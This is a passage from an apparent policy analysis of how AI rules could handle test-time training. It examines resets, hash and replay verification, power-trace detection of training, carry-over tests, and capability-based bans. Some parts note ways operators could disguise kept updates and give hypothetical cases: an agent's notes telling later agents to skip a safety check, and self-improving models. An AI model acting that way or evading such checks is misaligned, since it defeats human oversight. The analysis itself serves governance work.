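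Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches fall between levels. This hardly affects their argument about testing, but it would matter more in a statute. A law that copied their definition would allow updates that are later undone, while one that copied their list of examples might ban them.

### How far a change goes and whether people can read it

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the 2026 LessWrong sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, distinguishes updates in other ways. It separates bounded updates from unbounded ones, and text-based updates, which people can usually read and delete, from weight-based updates, which they usually can't. It also treats opaque memories as riskier when many copies of a model share them. The post presents all of these as matters of degree and says people may be able to interpret some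 weight changes.

A persistence rule does not account for how easily people can interpret an update or how much it could change the model. Suppose a chatbot saves the note "prefers metric units" about a user. The note is short, and anyone can read it. The adapter that TTT-Discover trains on about 410 million tokens is much harder to interpret and could change the model far more, but the operator discards it after use. The strict version of the rule would prohibit the note and permit the adapter.

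Resetting also doesn't stop a model from getting worse within a session, so it protects the next user but not the current one. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current language models already lose abilities and become less reliable at refusing harmful requests over long exchanges, even though their weights don't change. The persistence test therefore works better as a limit on accumulated change than as a complete safety rule, and its value depends on how long a sequence can last.

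### A sequence that runs for weeks

An AI agent running at 50 tokens a second would process about 91 million tokens in three weeks. At one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, as in TTT-E2E, it would take about 91,000 steps. If the operator then restored the base weights, all of those updates would be temporary.

Kimi K3 could not do this in one sequence, because it would reach its million-token limit after about five and a half hours. A model that relied only on fixed-size memories would have no such limit.

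If a session is defined as one context window, whether the updates outlast the session depends on what counts as the window. TTT-E2E's attention covers about 8,000 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens spans about 16 windows of that size, and the updates persist from one to the next. If the whole text counts as a single window, the updates don't persist beyond it.

A time limit would help, though the right length is unclear. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in a system's state could grow exponentially as it learns, as in weather forecasting, and that long contexts can lock a model into a pattern of behaviour. They suggest "gated adaptation", which would stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where testers can reliably predict its behaviour. They treat where that point lies as an empirical question. Until it is answered, a regulator could base the limit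 on the tests. If an institute had tested a model on sequences of up to a million tokens, the operator would have to reset it by the time it had processed a million tokens.

The number of people who share a sequence matters too. A company could run one assistant that reads every employee's messages as a single continuous text. What one employee wrote would then affect the answers another received, even though no update was kept after a sequence ended. CodeBot's operator could likewise describe six months of conversations with thousands of users as one sequence.

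### Saved, resumed and copied memories

An operator can also save a memory before resetting it. Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that a service using Titans would need a separate memory state for each user or session, which makes it harder to process many users' requests together. He expects that at a large enough scale, keeping weight updates would make more sense than recomputing them for every session. His example is a company that pays for a continually updated version of a model trained on its code and internal documents.

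Saved states can be small. If each of Kimi K3's 69 memory layers had 100 matrices, they would hold about 113 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 226 megabytes, and the count is roughly 1/25,000 of the model's parameters. (A complete copy of the session would also need the caches of the other 24 layers.)

Suppose a user stops work in the evening, the service saves the memory, and the user resumes from the same point the next morning. The break does not change the answers. A sensible rule would treat both sessions as one sequence and require a reset when the task ends.

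Copying is harder to classify. An operator could have Kimi K3 read a long product manual once, save the resulting state, and start 10,000 customers' conversations from copies of it. This is a kept update, because it carries over to separate inputs. But the saved state depends only on the base weights and the text, so the operator could get the same behaviour by putting the manual in front of every customer's prompt. Copying the state only avoids processing the manual 10,000 times. An operator can do the same with the KV cache of an ordinary transformer, and it would be odd to prohibit copying while allowing the method that takes more computation.

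The objection to kept updates is much stronger when the saved state comes from a customer's conversation, because nobody tested the model after that conversation and the state contains traces of what the customer wrote. If the operator started each day's conversations from the previous day's final state, the service would learn continuously, as CodeBot does. A rule could allow a state computed from a fixed text that the operator discloses, treat it as part of the released model, and let the institute test it. The rule could still prohibit starting one customer's session from a state that another customer's text produced.

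### One omitted reset

The online variant of the 2019 image-recognition method differs from the standard version mainly in that it does not reset the parameters between images. When the two are run on 50,000 unrelated photographs, the standard version passes the persistence test, but the online version counts as a modification.

The result looks strange if the concern is the amount of training, because the rule allows the version that trains ten times as much. The standard version, at ten gradient steps per image, takes 500,000 steps over the stream, while the online version takes 50,000. Supporters can defend this because each of the 500,000 steps affects only one photograph. But following the rule would also mean losing the online version's large gains in accuracy on corrupted images.

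The answer could also change with the source of the images. If all 50,000 were frames from one robot's camera, the operator could reasonably call the video a single input and discard the updates at the end. The same program's updates would then be temporary. For the rule to give consistent results, someone has to decide before the program runs what counts as one input.

### Lessons that survive in notes

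Suppose an agent spends a week working on a company's software, updating its weights as it works, and writes a file of advice for later agents. The operator then restores the base weights, which erases the agent's updates. The next agent reads the file and begins with some of what the first one learned.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* anticipates agents that save important conclusions from a session, either in their weights or in a memory bank. If many agents share the memory, one agent's conclusion can spread to the others. As an early example, the post mentions coding agents that share a single instruction file.

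A 2,000-word file of notes takes up about 12 kilobytes. The changing part of the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E takes up 176 megabytes at two bytes per number, about 15,000 times as much, so the notes can preserve only a small part of what the update could hold. But size is a poor guide to risk, because one instruction to later agents to skip a safety check could matter more than millions of small weight changes.

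The company has kept nothing under the narrow version of the persistence test, but it has modified the system under the strict version, which also counts every chatbot that remembers a user's name as modified. There is a reasonable case for treating notes more leniently, because a person can read, correct and delete them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a filter can check the text an agent retained as well as what the agent saw. These arguments are about legibility rather than persistence, since notes last just as long as a kept weight update would. The post also points out that text files are easier to copy than weights, which is a disadvantage.

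### What "discarded" would have to mean

These cases suggest that a rule that uses the word "discarded" must also specify when the reset happens, which state must return to its starting values, and what the operator may do with copies.

The boundary could be the end of one customer's task or a maximum number of tokens, whichever came first. The rule would also need to specify whose inputs can share a sequence. It might be reasonable to let a team working on one project share a sequence, but letting all of a service's customers do so would defeat the rule's purpose.

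The state has to include every number computed from the text that can affect later output, so resetting the obvious weights may not be enough. In Titans, for example, the momentum term S stores the previous change to the memory M. Suppose an operator resets one entry of M to 0 but leaves its momentum at 0.8. With the earlier settings of η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and a first token whose gradient is zero, the new momentum is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the memory entry becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. That value comes entirely from the previous user's text. Caches, adapters and any notes that the rule covers would also have to be reset.

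Copies include backups, files for recovering from a crash, and states on other machines. Requiring that nobody could reconstruct an update would be impractical, because anyone with the base weights, the update rule and a log of the text can recompute it, and an inspector may need that log. A more workable rule would prohibit a sequence from starting with, or reading, a state computed in an earlier one unless the developer had declared that state and an institute had tested it. The operator could then keep logs for inspection but not use them to carry learning forward. The rule would also have to cover training a new version on the logs, which an operator could do with any chatbot, though existing rules on training may already cover this.

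### Whether an inspector could check the reset

MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed verification rules of the proposals discussed earlier. In Article VII, Scher and colleagues would require continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, require operators to declare their workloads, and rerun those workloads to confirm the declarations. If these methods gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The methods are meant to find prohibited activities such as large training runs, so using them to check whether a model resets between users would be new.

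#### Hashing the weights

An inspector can hash the base weights before and after a period of use to check whether they changed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents a system for proving how a language model produced its output, publishes hashes of the model's main weights and of the data used to scale its activations, so that a change to either is detectable.

Gradient steps during inference do not change the base hash for Kimi K3 or TTT-Discover. But if a program runs TTT-E2E by overwriting the loaded weights, their hash changes while the model processes a text and should return to its original value afterwards. A different hash at the start of the next text would mean the operator had not restored the weights.

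Matching hashes show that the base weights are unchanged, but they don't show that the next session used only those weights. CodeBot could store everything it had learned in an adapter and still have the same base hash after six months. The inspector would need to hash the complete starting state of each session, including the fast weights, any adapter and the momentum.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests another check on memory, in which devices that record traffic between servers might be able to confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as a given model's weights. This could limit the memory left for a second large model. The check is too coarse to confirm that Kimi K3's changing memory has been reset, because that memory is so small compared with the model.

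#### Replaying a logged sequence

A verifier can test the reset more directly by replaying the run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes methods in which a verifier runs the model again on the logged text and compares the activations with the original ones. For a model with temporary updates, the verifier would start from the base weights, apply the same update rule to the same text, and compare the results.

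In the toy example, suppose the log shows that the second user submitted (1, 3) and received 4. A replay from the base weights gives 3.5, so the layer can't have started that user's session from those weights. The start of a session is the best place to look for such differences, because a memory's old contents can fade. If its gate shrank them to 0.9 of their size at each token, only about 0.5 per cent would remain after 50 tokens.

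Replays rarely match exactly, even when nothing is wrong. *DiFR* (2025) attributes this to small numerical errors, and addresses it by using the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and comparing each output token with the prediction of a trusted copy. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish normal output from that of a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. This is some evidence that replay could detect fairly small differences in weights, although the reported tests covered compression, sampling errors and simulated bugs, not omitted resets.

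Gradient steps make replay more difficult because a numerical error can change an update, which then changes the calculations for all the text that follows. How fast such errors would grow in practice is unclear, but the verifier might have to allow larger differences late in a long sequence. Gradient steps also add computation. By the rough estimate used earlier for training, replaying TTT-E2E could take up to three times as much computation as replaying a model with frozen weights.

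The verifier also can't start in the middle of the text without knowing the weights at that point. *Seal, Then Sample* divides a calculation into chunks and relies on registered weights for each one, so that a verifier can check a sample of the chunks. With test-time training, the weights for a chunk depend on all the earlier chunks. An operator could save the weights after every update, but for a text of 128,000 tokens and the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, this would mean 128 copies of 176 megabytes each. Together they would take up about 22.5 gigabytes, while the text takes up less than one megabyte. They would also be the kind of copies that the rule is supposed to control.

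A successful replay shows that the base weights and the update rule could have produced the logged output, but not that the operator deleted the updated weights afterwards. *Seal, Then Sample* makes the related point that proving a replay is correct is not evidence that an earlier run took place. A rule about how each session starts is therefore easier to check than a rule that requires deletion.

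#### Recognising training from outside

Inspectors may also be able to recognise training without seeing the text or the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip, recording 930 five-second traces across 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The moment when training updates the weights was especially easy to recognise.

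The rhythm of power draw also helps distinguish training from inference. In the power model of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training and fine-tuning produce repeating patterns, with a slower rhythm and deeper drops for fine-tuning, while inference has no characteristic frequency. A service that ran TTT-E2E for many users might fall between these cases, because different users' gradient steps would happen at different times and the combined power draw could lose its rhythm. These results alone don't show how a classifier would label such a service.

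Communication between chips can also help distinguish training from inference. In large training runs, many chips process different data and have to combine their gradients, so training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth than inference, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft would let inspectors restrict the bandwidth between chips, or the speed of the chips' memory, to separate the two. But an update for one user may need no gradients from anyone else, and slow connections between servers would then do little to prevent it.

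*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a one-way connection, in which chips with a model's early layers can send data to chips with its later layers but receive nothing back. This would block ordinary training, which sends gradients backwards through the whole model. A delta-rule layer computes its update locally and would be unaffected. TTT-E2E changes only MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks, so its gradients need to go back only through that quarter. If one group of chips held all those blocks, the one-way connection would not interrupt the updates. According to the same paper, traffic within a server is probably not a useful signal, because training and inference both benefit from splitting work across the server's chips.

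These methods matter beyond test-time training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposed rules on AI computing depend on detecting when a developer is training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their architectures converge, and that no comprehensive framework yet exists for governing computation at inference time.

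Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to apply the persistence test. The standard image method and its online variant both take gradient steps, but they differ in whether the program resets the weights between images. A power trace could reveal the steps but not the reset. Inspectors would learn more from the program itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes recording random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips, including the small programs the chips run, and comparing these samples with the code that the operator declared. If the declared code included a reset, this comparison could help confirm that the operator was running it.

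An inspector can also test directly for carry-over by telling the model an invented fact in one session, such as a code word for a fictional city, and asking about it in a new session. If the model answers correctly more often than chance would allow, something carried over. If a fault caused 1 per cent of sessions to begin without a reset, the chance that it would affect at least one of 300 independent pairs of sessions is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The model might still fail to recall the fact, so the inspector would need more pairs in practice. The test can't find saved states that the operator isn't using, but it needs no access to the weights, and it can detect learning stored in a memory matrix, an adapter, a cache or a file of notes.

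## The view that rules should not refer to weights at all

A legislature could avoid deciding what counts as a weight by writing a rule that doesn't mention weights. The rule could ban systems that can do certain things, limit how their behaviour may change, or place duties on the companies that build them. Kimi K3's memory matrices would then matter only if they affected what the model did.

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), the law professor Wilf-Townsend argues that learning during use undermines rules aimed at a fixed model. This is part of the case for rules that do not refer to weights. However, he does not propose removing weights from the law, and he doubts one of the main substitutes, so the full view described here is a reconstruction.

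### Models that change in their users' hands

Wilf-Townsend uses "test-time training" as another name for continual learning, by which he means a model's ability to update what it has encoded using information it receives after its initial training. Machine-learning researchers also use the term for methods, such as TTT-E2E, that restore the weights after each input. He worries mainly about lasting change, so his argument fits CodeBot, the hypothetical assistant that learns from its users, much better than Kimi K3. He concedes that learning in use may be no more than better memory or a longer context window, which fairly describes what Kimi K3's memory layers provide.

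Lasting changes could give a model a new ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back a behaviour that its developer had removed, such as a bias. Either would weaken a rule that classifies models before release. SB 53 and the EU AI Act use the amount of training computation as a rough guide to how capable a model is, which becomes less reliable if the model keeps improving afterwards. A model that an audit correctly found to give little help with biological weapons could later learn more while working in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory. There would also be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could be the "nail in the coffin of model-based approaches to regulation."

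Frequent updates are already a practical problem. Wilf-Townsend notes that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day. At four updates a day, a rule that required a new evaluation after every change to the weights would lead to 1,460 evaluations a year.

An "entity-based" rule instead regulates the company's policies and practices. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would weaken this approach too. AI developers are good targets for regulation because they understand their models and control what the models can do, but continual learning would move some of that control to people who understand the models much less. In his example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for a long time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate.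 The developer had the expertise but did not make the change, and the agent who did could hardly have foreseen it.

This objection is strongest for models that people run on their own computers. If CodeBot runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record every update and reverse the bad ones. Moonshot can't do this for a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, and the user could remove the memory reset without telling anyone. A legislature could put the duties on whoever runs the updates, but that might be a single insurance agent. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual users' copies and warns that this could raise privacy concerns. He also suggests regulating how developers allow their models to change, which would let a regulator examine the update rule once instead of watching every user.

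### Banning a system for what it can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines the systems it would ban by their capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that it remains in committee. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a weaker source, gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and says both were still in committee after the November elections.

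Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at least equal to people's in a wide variety of fields. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It doesn't mention weights, parameters or training.

The sponsors' press release for the introduced bill, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a narrower category. It requires that the system exceed human performance across "most domains" and omits the phrase about easy modification. The bill itself may still contain that phrase, and S. 2938 has a similar clause, so the phrase is worth applying to the three kinds of update.

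Nobody has to modify a model for its memory layers to update. Kimi K3 changes its memory whenever it processes text, so the released model already "exhibits" anything it can do after processing a million tokens. A tester would only have to give it enough text to observe those capabilities.

Restored updates are harder to classify because "easily" could refer to money, time or skill. TTT-Discover costs about $500 per problem and its method is public, so many people would call it easy. But each run makes the model better at one problem, while the definition requires a broad range. A court might have to decide whether a model has broad capabilities if anyone can train it to excel at any single problem for $500, but never at two problems at once. Preparing a model for In-Place TTT takes more work. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 35 billion tokens takes about

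6 × 4 billion × 35 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about 14 hours on 16 H100 chips at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume. This is easy for a company but not for most individuals, and the measured gains were only a few percentage points.

Each update CodeBot keeps is effortless because the program makes it automatically. But reaching a new level of ability might take six months and thousands of users, which few people would call easy.

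The clause also covers changes that nobody has made. An operator could not escape the ban by promising to reset the model, because the definition depends on what the system could become. This removes much of the incentive to disguise kept updates as temporary ones. But a model's legal status then also depends on the best known method of improving it. If researchers published a much stronger form of test-time training, a legal model could become illegal with no change to its file. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, although Tom's Guide describes them as applying to certain people who break the law recklessly, which would probably exclude a developer who could not have foreseen the new method.

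The capability is also harder to measure than skill at solving mathematics problems. Testers can't safely check whether a model could overthrow a government, so they would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers, and experts could disagree about the inference. A capability test also needs an existing model, so a ban that relied on tests alone would apply only after someone had built the dangerous system.

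The bill partly deals with this by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Landes reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. If so, the pause still needs a definition of training, although the permanent ban does not.

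Casar has also said that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A memory that resets to its starting values after each text does not build a more advanced model. CodeBot might do so if its updates made it better at programming and it then worked on its own successor.

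### Testing the path a system takes

A single capability test measures a system at one moment. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating a learning system's trajectory, the path its behaviour takes as it gains experience. They describe the system at each point by a "behavioural profile", covering what it can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. A memory matrix, an adapter and a file of notes all matter in the same way, through their effect on the profile.

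The tester wants to know which profiles the system can reach, how likely each one is, and where a particular copy is heading. Pacchiardi and colleagues would find out in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that works roughly as follows:

1. The tester runs the system through long series of sessions, many of them in parallel. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choice of what to do next.
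2. The system receives feedback and learns from it, as it would in use.
3. At regular intervals, the tester suspends the learning and runs ordinary tests of ability and safety.
4. The tester uses the results to train a monitor, a program that takes a system's current state and its upcoming inputs and predicts its future profile.

The pause in step 3 keeps CodeBot from learning from the tests. Pausing doesn't work for Kimi K3, which cannot read a test question without updating its memory. The tester would instead save the memory, ask the question, and restore the saved memory before continuing.

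All this requires much more than questioning a finished model. The tester needs the update rule as well as the model, permission to save and copy its state, and simulated users who behave like real ones. The number of runs can also become very large. Suppose one user history in 10,000 leads the system to a dangerous profile. With 300 simulated histories, the tester would have about a 97 per cent chance (0.9999^300) of missing the problem, yet a service with a million users would have about 100 dangerous copies. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, the tester would need about 30,000 histories. If each contained a million tokens, the system would process 30 billion tokens, not counting the tests in step 3.

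More runs may not be enough, because the monitor works only if small differences in a system's state lead to small differences in its later behaviour. Suppose two copies differ by one part in a million and the difference doubles with every session. After 20 sessions it has grown about a million times, and a prediction for one copy is of little use for the other. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend useful predictions by only about ten sessions. A system may also be able to settle into several patterns of behaviour, so runs that all end in a harmless pattern, however many there are, do not rule out a harmful one.

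Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest that developers choose update rules that are easier to predict. Under a "contractive" rule, for example, differences between two copies shrink as both receive the same inputs. A single delta-rule layer has this property within the usual range of β. Suppose one copy of the layer from the two-token example has read token A and another has read nothing. Their matrices are [[0, 0], [1, 0]] and zero, which differ by a distance of 1. After both read token B, the matrices are

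[[0.6, 0.8], [0.64, −0.48]] and [[0.6, 0.8], [0, 0]],

and the distance has fallen to √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8. A gate would shrink it further. This does not prove that Kimi K3 as a whole is contractive, because the keys in its later layers depend on what the earlier layers return. But it shows that some test-time updates could be easier to predict than others, a difference that a ban on changing weights would ignore.

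Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the connection to law for future work. A regulator using their method would still have to decide how many simulated histories are enough and how rare dangerous ones must be.

### Requiring the same answers to the same inputs

A rule could instead require a system to keep giving the same result for the same input, as medical algorithms that the FDA calls "locked" do. For a language model, which picks words partly at random, the equivalent would be to keep the probability of each possible answer unchanged for the same input.

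In Pacchiardi and colleagues' notation, a language model is locked if

p(y | z_(s,0), x) = p(y | z_(0,0), x)

for every session s, every input x and every answer y, where x is the whole text of a session. The persistence test in the previous section required the starting states themselves to be equal. The locked test requires only equal answers, so an operator could reorganise the weights without breaking the rule. Kimi K3 and TTT-E2E pass if they reset properly. CodeBot fails, as does a chatbot that remembers its user's name.

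Treating the whole session as the input also helps distinguish *Hair-Trigger Alignment*'s models P and Q, which give the same answers before an update. If each session includes a gradient step, P returns 1.21 after the step and Q returns about 11.01, so replacing one with the other would break the rule.

The rule still needs a definition of "input", because CodeBot would pass if its input included every correction it had ever received. A regulator also can't use the rule to determine whether a system is dangerous, since a locked model may be dangerous from the start. The rule prohibits useful changes as well as harmful ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a frozen coding assistant trained in January has no information about software libraries released in March.

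Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Vokinger and others that favours monitoring medical devices after approval and running standard tests while the algorithm learns. This would permit adaptive devices but would give up the simplicity of the locked definition. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are another compromise, because they allow changes that the provider planned and documented in advance.

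The rule would also be hard to check, because nobody can compare a model's answers to every possible text. The easiest evidence that a function has not changed is a matching hash of the weights, together with a check that the operator is running the same program from the same starting state. Anyone enforcing a rule that defined stability without mentioning weights would therefore probably still use them as evidence.

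### Choosing a limit for drift

Unlike the locked standard, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's drift bound would allow some learning before a system needed a new evaluation. The Initiative says none of its proposed responses, including this one, is fully developed, and it doesn't suggest how to set the bound.

The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. The gradient step in the toy layer moved its weights from (0.5, 1) to (0.7, 1.1), a distance of about 0.22, and raised its output for (1, 3) by 0.5. A step of the same length in another direction could have changed that output by any amount from 0 to about 0.71.

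Measuring behaviour avoids this, but the result depends on which tests the regulator includes. Suppose an institute uses 1,000 questions, of which 100 are harmful requests, and sets the limit at a 3 per cent change in the answers. A model's refusals could fall from 98 of the 100 harmful requests to 78 and the model would stay within the limit if only those 20 answers, or 2 per cent, changed. A separate limit for refusals would catch this, but testers can't list every behaviour that might change. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often because its training rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style. Standard tests are unlikely to have checked for that change.

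The limit also has to be larger than chance variation. If a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests on average, two tests of 100 requests each could easily differ by two percentage points even though the model has not changed. A limit of one percentage point would therefore cause frequent false alarms. Using 10,000 requests per test reduces the typical difference to about 0.2 points but makes each check 100 times as large.

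The starting point for measuring drift also matters. If every new evaluation sets a new starting point, ten successive falls of one point would lower the refusal rate from 98 to 88 per cent without breaking a one-point limit. Measuring from the original version prevents this, but CodeBot would eventually reach any fixed limit just by learning about new software. Because a drift bound measures only change, further tests are needed to distinguish improvement from harm.

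A limit on behaviour would also apply to frozen models such as GPT-5, whose stated beliefs shifted during long debates that Geng and colleagues ran. Anyone who wants rules to ignore weights should accept this result, since the user receives the changed answers either way. But the regulator would have to choose between a limit loose enough to allow long conversations and one strict enough to constrain CodeBot.

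The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could give earlier warnings. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check those features after every batch of updates. Current methods mostly assume that the model stays fixed, and the Initiative says the tools for tracking such features through learning don't yet exist. To use them, inspectors would need access to the model's internals, including its weights.

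### What regulators lose without weights

Weights have practical advantages that these substitutes lack. An inspector can count a model's parameters and estimate its training computation before anyone uses the model, and a limit on computation can stop developers before they finish a dangerous model. A hash can show within minutes that two data centres hold the same file. Reading the weights can also reveal a hidden difference, like the one between P and Q, before it causes harm.

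A government can also secure or delete weights. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. For a neural network, this would largely mean finding and erasing every copy of its weights, so the government would need to deal with weights to enforce even a ban written in terms of capabilities.

But a regulator can learn little about how a model behaves from the count and the hash. The table shows how each rule would treat the three kinds of update, assuming the regulator could apply the rule.

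| Rule | Memory-layer update | Restored update | Kept update | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability definition | Matters only if the model gains a banned ability while reading | Matters if an easy update could produce a banned ability, even if nobody has made it | Treated like a restored update | The most dangerous abilities are hard to test, and tests need a finished model |
| Duties on companies | Falls on the developer, who chose the update rule | Falls on the developer or on whoever added the updates | Unclear if users cause the change | The company may lack control, and monitoring users threatens their privacy |
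| Trajectory evaluation | Tests at several points in long texts | Tests with the updates switched on | Tests over many simulated histories, then monitoring | Expensive, and can miss rare histories |
| Locked function | Allowed if the memory resets | Allowed if the base weights return | Prohibited if it changes later answers | Prohibits useful learning and does not measure danger |
| Drift bound | Allowed while behaviour stays within the limit | Allowed while behaviour stays within the limit | Allowed up to the limit, then needs a new evaluation | Nobody has an accepted way to choose the distance |
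| Plain weight-based rule | Unclear, because the matrix may or may not count as weights | Covered while the weights differ | Covered | Can prohibit harmless updates and miss learning stored as text |
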